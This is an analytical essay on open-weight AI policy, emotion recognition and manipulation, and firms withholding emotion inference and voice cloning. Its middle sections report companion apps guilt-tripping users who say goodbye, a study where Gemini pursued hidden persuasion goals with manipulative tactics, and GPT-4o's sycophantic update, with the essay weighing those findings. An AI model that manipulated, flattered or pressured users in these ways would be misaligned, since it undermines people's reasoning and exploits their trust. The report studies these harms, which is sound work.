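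So open weights let many firms build products they might otherwise have had to buy from a large American laboratory, but they have not produced an even spread of suppliers. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounts for 942 million of the 2.04 billion downloads, or 46%. In February 2026 it had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight developers combined, though a new release that month probably inflated the gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide adoption can reinforce such a lead by helping the developer improve the model, which then attracts more users.

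On the other hand, leaders in this market have not lasted long. Mistral led at first, then Meta's Llama, then Qwen. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the tokens processed by the ten most-used open models fell from 37% to nothing within a year. An open model's users can leave quickly because they have no contract to end, and another host often already offers the replacement.

Lambert and Brand also report that about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are tiny compared with frontier models. Measured by tokens, however, DeepSeek's very large models are among the most used. Still, much of what open developers gain seems to come from small models that few people want to restrict, and a government could be strict about the most dangerous releases without affecting most of that gain.

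The two committees set out to examine whether firms were "forced to choose between expensive or proprietary U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted, but they did not conclude that American firms should go back to closed models. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists their remedies, which include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

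### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute became public in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the most powerful open-weight model. Reports followed that US officials might restrict Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing such restrictions. It had 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. PPC Land counted 77 around 27 July, and Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 by 3 August. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

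The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and also among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. A firm can use a small specialised model for everyday work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. This is sensible advice, and it fits the download figures. But it supports open models behind the frontier at least as well as open models at the frontier, which are the ones that had alarmed the officials.

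On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They add that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The shutdown of Fable 5 six weeks earlier is an example, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks it made the fear of government restrictions reasonable. Open weights protect against that kind of failure but help less against a defect inside a popular model. By February 2026, 69% of new adaptations started from Qwen, so a flaw in Qwen's training could pass into many of them. The House committees worry about this because developers who build a product on an adapted model need not disclose where the model came from.

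The letter also defends distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. The signatories call it a normal technique and ask lawmakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted rules instead of broad restrictions. Much depends on which kinds of distillation count as unlawful. The White House had just accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and the House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. LAION trained its emotion models on Gemini's labels and on voices produced by an OpenAI model, and nobody has accused it of fraud. An open developer may think it unfair that only rich companies can train a model from scratch, while a laboratory that spent hundreds of millions may think it unfair that a rival can copy much of the result for a fraction of the price.

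The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the model and modified versions are difficult to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response and ask for public investment in computing, data and testing.

Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Shepard (2026), writing for Fortune, notes that wider adoption of open models could raise those sales. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* makes the same point about Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which build or distribute open models. Google and OpenAI signed after that article appeared. DoorDash also signed, and the House committees later named it as a user of Chinese models. Laboratories that keep their best models private could sign and continue to do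 so, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. By then, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic had become the most prominent company not to sign, and critics accused it of wanting to ban its competition. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", which cost only the computing needed to run them.

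He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes its weights, and that the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He accepts that open weights can increase this risk, but argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

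Amodei proposes three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disputes their assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

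Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells hosted access to closed models, and each of the three measures would also hinder its competitors, including the company that allegedly copied Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic stokes fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The statement does not fit the crudest version of this charge, because Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models even though, as he points out, it would have helped Anthropic's sales. He also speaks well of proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

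The same safety test can affect open and closed models very differently. A closed model might pass because its developer filters requests, while an open model with identical abilities fails because users can remove its safeguards. Such rules do put open developers at a disadvantage, as the AI Frontiers commentary complains, but that is not unfair in itself if the open version really is more dangerous. It would become unfair if the testers exaggerated the danger, or if they failed open models whenever the evidence was unclear. The commentary accepts that governments could require outside evaluations of frontier models before release. It differs from Amodei mainly on what should happen when the results are uncertain. The commentary argues that publication should be the default, with restrictions only where there is confident evidence of harm. Amodei wants tests to decide and does not say what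 should happen when they are inconclusive.

Neither position covers emotion recognition in much detail. Amodei wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), but his list does not include manipulation. An emotion recogniser would pass such tests easily, so it would presumably count as harmless under his approach.

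### Would cheap hosted access be enough?

If fairness requires only that small developers can use a capability, a large laboratory could meet that requirement by renting out access at a low price while keeping the weights private. Whether access is enough depends on what the developer wants to do.

| Aim | Would the developer's own hosted service do? |
|---|---|
| Add emotion scores to an app | Yes, while the price and terms stay acceptable |
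| Compete with the company that built the model | Only if its terms allow this, and it can change them |
| Find out why the model misreads certain faces | Only in part, by sending test pictures and studying the answers |
| Keep recordings on the user's own device | No |
| Keep a product running if the supplier withdraws | No |

In 2023, LAION petitioned for a publicly funded computing centre to train open models. According to The Decoder, it complained that companies such as OpenAI offer only an interface to their models, which limits what researchers can study. A large laboratory could partly address this by giving selected researchers deeper access under an agreement. But the laboratory would then choose who may investigate it, which is awkward if the research is likely to be critical.

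A developer can offer both open weights and hosted access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats access to weights, the freedom a licence gives and paid hosting as separate choices, and notes that Alibaba publishes Qwen models while also selling hosted access to them, as IBM does with its Granite models. Airbnb uses a hosted Qwen model, but because the weights are public, a company other than Alibaba can host it. A low price is much safer for the customer when it results from competition among several hosts than when it comes from a single supplier, which can withdraw it.

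Cheap hosted access gives an ordinary app developer most of what fair competition requires. It does little for independence, and it doesn't work at all for recordings that should not leave a person's phone. A government that wanted more competition without more publication could also subsidise computing for small developers. The signatories of the July letter ask for this, and Schuhmann called for a government-funded AI supercomputer in 2023. But LAION wanted to publish the models it trained there, so public computing would only have delayed the question of release.

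### If rivals already have the tool

The fact that large laboratories have a capability is a good argument for giving it to everyone else if it is harmless, but not if it harms people. Another translation model harms nobody and lets more people read what they could not read before. A company that uses emotion scores to push callers into purchases they later regret may put its competitors at a disadvantage, but stopping that company is a better remedy than giving competitors the same scores, which would only increase the number of callers under pressure.

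One exception is a tool that also protects people from its own misuse. Software that finds security flaws can do this, because a system's owner can use it to find and repair them first. Emotion recognition offers little protection of this kind. The other exception is a tool already so widespread that one more release hardly matters. Schuhmann made a version of this argument in 2023, when he told Sifted journalist Smith that "models will get more powerful anyway" and that citizens, researchers and companies should have the means to keep pace. This exception depends on the marginal risk of a particular release, which may still be large when three or four companies already have the capability. A regulator can find, inspect and fine those companies, but it cannot do the same with thousands of anonymous downloaders.

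A few large companies could still do more damage than all the downloaders together, because they reach far more people. That is a reason to worry about them, but publishing the weights leaves their capabilities intact and may even make their behaviour worse. If detecting doubt in a caller's voice increases sales, and every sales firm can download a model that does it, a firm that refuses on principle will lose business to those that don't. The same pressure makes beneficial products cheaper and better, so whether competition in emotion recognition is good for the public depends on what buyers use it for. L3S Research Center's *Understanding, Developing and Openly Sharing Emotional AI* quotes Schuhmann's hope for research that is "open, safe and usable for everyone". These three aims are compatible for a phone app that helps its user to read faces, but making the sales tool usable for everyone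 makes it less safe.

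## Does emotion recognition make manipulation easier?

Emotion recognition probably helps with some kinds of manipulation, but there is little direct evidence. Experiments show that chatbots working from text alone can change opinions, steer purchases and keep people in conversations they meant to end. In the few experiments where a machine adapted to a person's mood, people liked it better or helped it more but did not clearly become easier to persuade.

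### From a caller's voice to a sale

The imagined sales tool has to succeed at four steps. It must sense a signal, such as the caller's tone, and infer a state from it, such as doubt. It must then choose a message that suits that state, and the message must change what the caller does.

Some invented figures show how these steps combine. Suppose half of all callers are doubtful. Reassurance persuades 12% of doubtful callers and 8% of the rest to buy, while pressure persuades 8% of doubtful callers and 12% of the rest. A tool that cannot detect doubt sells to 10% of callers, whichever message it uses. A tool that detects doubt perfectly and chooses the message to match sells to 12%. If the tool judges 68% of callers correctly, which is how often LAION's best voice model agrees with a majority of experts, it sells to 10.7%.

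In this example the gain equals (2*a* − 1) × *d* ÷ 2, where *a* is the detector's accuracy and *d* is the difference in success between the right message and the wrong one. Seven extra sales in 1,000 calls would matter to a company that makes a million calls. But if both messages work equally well on everyone, *d* is zero and even a perfect detector adds nothing. The danger of a detector therefore depends as much on whether mood changes which message works as on its accuracy.

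### Sensing a signal and inferring a state

People may show a machine less than they feel, which would limit even an accurate recogniser. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people talked to an agent that tried to make them happy. Most reported feeling happy afterwards, but their faces had shown little emotion during the conversation. Callers may well be more expressive with a human salesperson.

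A manipulator can also learn much about people's moods without a camera or microphone, because people often reveal them in what they say or type, and a program can ask. Recognizing emotion from a face or voice adds most when someone is silent or their words hide what they feel, which is also when people would most resent having their emotions read.

### Choosing a message to suit the mood

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a tutoring chatbot that watches its user through a webcam. Software scores the user's face for seven basic emotions and converts the scores into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. Because a single video frame can mislead, the program keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is and acts only when the evidence persists. It can then choose among five tactics, such as giving a confused user an example or a bored user a summary. Each tactic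 has its own small add-on to the weights of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, and the program can switch add-ons between sentences of the same answer.

Twenty people used Aura, plain Llama-3 and GPT-4o to learn about easily confused concepts in subjects such as statistics and typography. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 before and after each task, and the researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 3 to 5 counts as 0.5. The average was 0.59 with Aura, 0.54 with GPT-4o and 0.41 with Llama-3. Conversations took 73 seconds with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama-3. Although people felt they had learned more with Aura, they answered about 90% of the test questions correctly with every system.

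No participant noticed when Aura changed its approach in the middle of an answer. In a tutor this is a sign of smooth design, but callers could not guard against a sales tool that adapted without their noticing.

Schuchert and Holz compared Aura with models that had neither the camera nor the five tactics, so it is unclear how much the camera contributed. A version that chose its tactics at random, or just gave shorter answers, might have done equally well.

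Aura was meant to teach people, whereas Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*. A small humanoid robot called NAO interviewed 42 university students about their study habits and argued for enough sleep and moderate coffee drinking. It used neutral lines with some students. With the others, it chose each line from eight versions to match the emotion that software had detected in the words of the student's last answer.

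The students rated their agreement with six statements about sleep and caffeine before and after the conversation, and the matched lines had no overall persuasive effect. Buracchio and colleagues report an exception for one statement in favour of moderate coffee drinking, but they give a p-value of 0.158 for it, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also removed the conversations in which the software often misread the student, which should have favoured the robot. But with only 34 conversations left to analyse, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

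The students did think the matching robot had more emotions, and they rated it higher for empathy, understanding and trust. A fraudster who spends weeks winning someone's confidence might find these impressions more useful than a quick change of opinion about coffee.

A 2013 experiment had more success with a cruder method. Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues describe it in *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*. 84 people played a guessing game with a robot head, which then asked them to help label up to 80 dull pictures. The robot used either, both or neither of two techniques with each person. One was to begin by asking how they were and replying "me too". The other was to shift its face and voice towards the mood they had reported in a questionnaire. People labelled 53 pictures on average when the robot did both, 49 after "me too" alone, 35 after the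 matched face and voice alone, and 32 after neither.

Only "me too" had a statistically significant effect, and it required no emotion recognition. In one group, 17 of 21 people said they were fine, so a robot that always said it was fine would have matched most of their answers.

A text chatbot's tone seems to have little effect on people's decisions on average. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) found that the tone of AI-written explanations had no significant overall effect on decisions. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), 360 people discussed a charitable donation with chatbots of different personalities. The personalities affected people's feelings and their opinion of the chatbot, but had no direct effect on donations. These averages could hide opposite effects on different people, a possibility that *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* raises but does not settle. A tool that matches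 its tone to each person would depend on such differences.

### Changing what people think and buy

The evidence is much stronger for the last step. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

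In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Models persuaded people best with facts, or claims that looked like facts. A model instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

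Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. The result counts against the idea that a persuader needs a detailed profile of its target. It does not rule out an advantage from emotion recognition, because none of the information the models received described how the person felt during the conversation.

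Emotion recognition might also make persuasion easier by keeping people in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through a long political discussion packed with facts. A program that detected boredom could shorten its answers or change its approach before the listener left. Aura's users reported more engagement than users of plain Llama-3, but no more than users of GPT-4o.

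Other experiments, such as those in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), also found that language models persuade well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals written by language models outperformed human ones, whether or not the appeals were personalised.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closest to the sales tool. Shoppers chose products with the help of a chatbot, and some of the products were sponsored. When the chatbot only placed sponsored products first, 27% of shoppers chose one. When it also tried to persuade them, about 61% did. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the share was 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 41% chose a sponsored product, still more than with placement alone.

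The persuaded shoppers valued their choices at least as much as the other shoppers valued theirs, so it is not obvious that the chatbot harmed them. Still, the seller had a large influence on what they chose, and telling them about this influence barely reduced it. To make manipulation easier, an emotion recogniser would have to improve on a chatbot that is already effective. A good test would use the same sales chatbot with three groups of callers, giving it real mood scores for the first group, scores taken from other callers for the second, and no scores for the third. None of the experiments described here did this.

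In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured manipulative tactics separately from their results. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a particular fund. The rest read one-sided information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

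More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards, but there was no significant difference between the two. On health, people did switch sides more often when the model was told to manipulate.

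Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. They may have backfired, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues studied only text and did not include companionship or romance, where emotional appeals might work better.

### Can a small open model match a large closed one?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether someone with limited resources could turn an open model into a strong persuader. They used two of Meta's models: Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is about fifty times larger. Fine-tuning the models on roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference to their persuasiveness.

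A reward model, which is a separate model that predicts how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, worked better. At every turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but less persuasive than the March 2025 version, the best closed model in the study, which moved opinions by 11.8 points.

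However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. The small open model therefore needed a large closed one to choose its words, and OpenAI could have cut off access. A persuader that ran independently would need an open reward model and thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured before and after. This looks feasible, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test it.

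Reward training does not require a large model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2022 system whose reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoidance of repetition. None of the system's models had more than 500 million weights.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

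On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The companion might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something interesting still to come, or claim that it would suffer alone. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which suggests that a product's purpose affects whether it manipulates users. Although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations. The figures therefore show how the apps respond to a goodbye after a short chat, not how often their customers experience manipulation.

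De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a goodbye. The companion sent one of six scripted replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting.

| Companion's reply | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
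| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the friendly goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to answer the other replies with short retorts. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as though they owed the chatbot an explanation.

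The experiment shows that an app can exploit curiosity and good manners to keep people on it against their stated wishes, although an extra minute and a half is far from addiction. The tactic is also risky for companies, because in another of the experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion was needy or coercive.

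The user had said they were leaving, so the companion did not need to recognise an emotion. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in conversation logs using a list of 60 phrases. But in three sets of logs, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. An app with access to the camera or microphone might also detect fading interest in users who don't say goodbye, and offer its hook before they leave. This is perhaps the most plausible way for emotion recognition to strengthen a tactic that already works.

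### Manipulation that nobody intended

A chatbot can exploit people's weaknesses even if its developer never asked for this. Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Suppose users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones. Although the gap is small, a model trained hard enough on approval will flatter users nearly every time, because a flattering answer is more likely to be approved.

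OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model too agreeable. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The update did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

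Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar side effect. When a reward model picked the most persuasive replies, the open models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had not rewarded falsehood. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making more claims. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it deliberately undermines a person's reasoning. By that definition, the sycophantic GPT-4o did not manipulate anyone unless the model itself had intentions. But if a chatbot's praise leads someone to make a reckless decision, the harm is the same whether or not the praise counts as manipulation.

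Emotion recognition could make this kind of accident more likely because it gives developers a constant supply of approval ratings. Few users press a thumbs-up button, but a face or voice model could score their reaction to every sentence. A well-meaning developer might use these scores to make users less frustrated. But people don't always look pleased when they hear good advice, so a model trained to please them would learn to avoid giving advice they dislike, even when it is good.

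Aura already uses a reward of this type. The program that chooses its tactics gains points when the user is engaged and loses points when the user is confused, frustrated or bored. Schuchert and Holz trained it on simulated sessions and limited it to five teaching tactics, which leaves little room for flattery. A system that could say anything and kept learning from its users' faces would have far more room to flatter them.

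### Paech and Schuhmann on the danger

TechCrunch raised the danger of manipulation in an article about emotional AI in June 2025, the month LAION released EmoNet. It quoted Sam Paech, who developed EQ-Bench, a test of how well language models understand emotions and social situations. Paech warned that careless use of rewards in training could produce manipulative models, and gave GPT-4o's sycophancy as an example. But he also thought emotional intelligence would counter manipulation, because a model that understands people can notice when a conversation is going wrong.

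In the same article, LAION's Christoph Schuhmann said that fear of people becoming addicted was a poor reason not to give them more power to solve their problems. Dataconomy's *EmoNet signals new wave of emotionally aware AI models* (2025) reports that he imagines an assistant that is part guardian angel and part qualified therapist and lets people monitor their mental health as they might monitor their blood sugar.

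Paech's warning has held up well. GPT-4o became sycophantic in much the way he describes, and Hackenburg and colleagues' reward for persuasion had an unwanted side effect.

His reassurance is less convincing. A model needs emotional intelligence to notice that someone is upset, but it could then suggest a break or ask for a subscription at that moment. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the same model, with the same understanding of people, used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to. Emotional intelligence will help against manipulation only if developers train the model to use it for the person's benefit, and the companion apps show that some developers have a financial reason to do the opposite. It would still be worth testing whether emotionally intelligent models flatter people less when the training is otherwise the same.

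Schuhmann is right that the possibility of addiction is not enough to decide whether emotion recognition should be released. Many useful products are habit-forming for some people, and withholding this one would also deprive people who want help reading faces. His argument is strongest when the person who takes the risk also controls the tool, such as someone who runs a mood-diary program on their own computer.

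Schuhmann's answer works less well when a company controls the tool and other people bear the risk. Most of the people who stayed after saying goodbye to a companion app had said again that they wanted to leave, so they were not pursuing a pleasure that a cautious critic wanted to deny them. Published weights would give more power to the app's builder, not to these users. The answer also covers only addiction, not deliberate misuse by salespeople, fraudsters and political campaigns.

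### What open release changes

Open release affects deliberate misuse more directly than it affects other harms, because no provider can close the account of a fraudster who runs a downloaded copy. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could train their own persuasive models and so avoid the safeguards on the largest closed models.

But hosting prevents only the misuse that a provider can recognise and is willing to stop. De Freitas and colleagues ran their manipulative companion on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4, and its most effective line was a polite request to say one more thing, which would be hard for a filter to flag. A company that sells emotion recognition may also be reluctant to investigate its best customers. Open release therefore adds most to misuse that is large-scale and easy to notice, such as scoring millions of calls to find vulnerable people.

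Well-meant products can cause harm without open release, and the best-known case involved a closed model. Releasing the weights changes how such a mistake spreads and how people can correct it. OpenAI's update reached a huge number of ChatGPT users within days, and OpenAI could withdraw it for all of them almost as quickly. If the model had been open, each app developer would have decided separately whether to adopt the update, and some might have tested it first and rejected it. But a developer who adopted it might never have replaced it if customers enjoyed the flattery.

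## What happened when companies withheld emotion recognition or voice cloning?

Microsoft withheld emotion recognition and OpenAI withheld voice cloning (producing synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person), but both capabilities remained easy to get elsewhere. Microsoft stopped selling emotion inference from faces in June 2022, while other companies continued to sell it. In March 2024, OpenAI decided not to release its voice-cloning tool to the general public, although start-ups already sold similar ones. Microsoft published a model that could clone voices in August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later, but volunteers already had copies.

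Withholding the technology let both companies control how people used their own products. Nobody knows whether it prevented any fraud, because the official figures do not record which tools criminals used.

### Microsoft stops selling emotion inference

Azure Face is a service hosted by Microsoft that takes photographs from developers and returns information about the faces in them. Until 2022 this included a guess at each person's emotional state, as well as their gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. On 21 June 2022 Microsoft closed these features to new customers and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

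Microsoft said its work with internal and outside researchers had raised concerns about privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and whether the link between expression and feeling holds across regions, groups and uses. It also feared that customers would use the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. So Microsoft worried at least as much that the scores were wrong as that they were powerful. The imagined sales tool is most dangerous when its scores are accurate, but inaccurate scores can lead a company to reject someone because of a misread face.

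Microsoft acted when several companies were pulling back from this kind of technology. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the privacy group Fight for the Future had campaigned that year against Zoom's plan to add "emotion AI", and that Amazon and Meta had scaled back their use of facial recognition. It is therefore hard to tell whether Microsoft was setting a norm or following one.

Microsoft kept the retired features for some accessibility uses, naming as an example Seeing AI, its own app that describes the world to blind and partially sighted people. This exception fits poorly with the stated reasons, since the link between expression and feeling is just as unreliable for a blind user. It is still defensible, because that user can check the app's guess against the conversation and nobody loses a job or a loan over it. But an independent developer of a rival app lost the feature while Microsoft's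 own app could keep using it. The programmer who wants to help people read faces would have been in the same position as that developer.

Microsoft kept some other sensitive features available but vetted the customers who used them. Customers who wanted to identify people from their faces had to apply and describe what they planned to do. According to Microsoft's notice to customers, the same rules covered the advanced features of Custom Neural Voice, its commercial tool for building synthetic voices. Microsoft was therefore already vetting customers for these features three years before it published VibeVoice for anyone to download.

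Customers who lost emotion inference could get it elsewhere. Haynes (2022), in *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*, noted that companies serving the advertising-screen industry commonly marketed the same estimates of mood, age and gender, in some cases to change the advertisement while a person was looking at it. Haynes, who covers that industry, had not known that Microsoft offered the service. Free software was also available. DeepFace, a library first published in 2020, estimated emotion, age and gender from a photograph, and LAION's much more detailed models followed in 2025.

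Emotion recognition therefore remained available after the withdrawal. Some customers probably switched to other suppliers as a result, but there is no count of how many switched and how many gave up on the idea. The withdrawal also gave critics some support, because they could now point out that one of the largest sellers had doubted the science behind its own product. Hume AI and LAION still offered emotion scores later.

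Microsoft's decision would also be harder to repeat today. In 2022 emotion inference was a separate feature that Microsoft could switch off. General-purpose models such as Gemini can now score emotions too, but not as a separate feature, so a supplier would have to filter requests or train the model to refuse them.

### OpenAI limits voice cloning to chosen partners

OpenAI announced its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, on 29 March 2024. The tool needs a text and a 15-second recording of someone speaking. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until the sound closely matches how that person would say the text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model needs no extra training for each new speaker. This is convenient for honest users, but it also means a short clip from a public video may be enough to imitate someone.

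OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and had used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023. Since that November, it had also offered developers six preset voices, all based on recordings by professional actors. In 2024, OpenAI withheld only the ability to add a voice of the user's choice.

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI gave the danger of misuse as its reason for withholding voice cloning and noted that the risks were especially prominent in an election year. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters had received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice.

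A small group of partners kept access:

- Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs for children.
- HeyGen, a video company, translated speech while keeping the speaker's voice.
- Dimagi trained community health workers in languages such as Swahili.
- Livox gave distinctive voices to people who cannot speak.
- Doctors at a Rhode Island neuroscience institute restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using the sound from a video made for a school project.

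These partners had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also added a watermark, a hidden mark that helps trace the audio, and monitored how the partners used the tool.

OpenAI hoped that others would use the delay to prepare. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and called for public education, policies to protect people's voices and better ways to trace synthetic media. But Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of it to the public. Downloadable models existed too. In 2023 the start-up Coqui had published the weights of XTTS, a model that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech. Outsiders could not test Voice Engine, so it is unclear how much better it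 was than these alternatives.

Specialised services already offered voice cloning, so determined fraudsters had no reason to wait for OpenAI. Its delay may still have done some good, because a cloning button inside ChatGPT would have reached a huge number of people who had never looked for such a service, and some of them would have misused it on impulse.

The restriction lasted for years. In June 2024 OpenAI also limited the speech of its newer GPT-4o model to preset voices. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced "broader access" to cloning under the name Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers, who had to contact OpenAI's sales staff. That limit still applied in October 2026. By then any paying developer could create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch, but could not request an imitation of a named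 person.

Eligible customers who want to clone a voice must supply two recordings, according to OpenAI's documentation. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to the synthetic copy. The other is the sample to imitate, and OpenAI rejects it if the two voices do not match. An organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. OpenAI said in 2024 that any broad release should include a check like this and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would refuse to copy.

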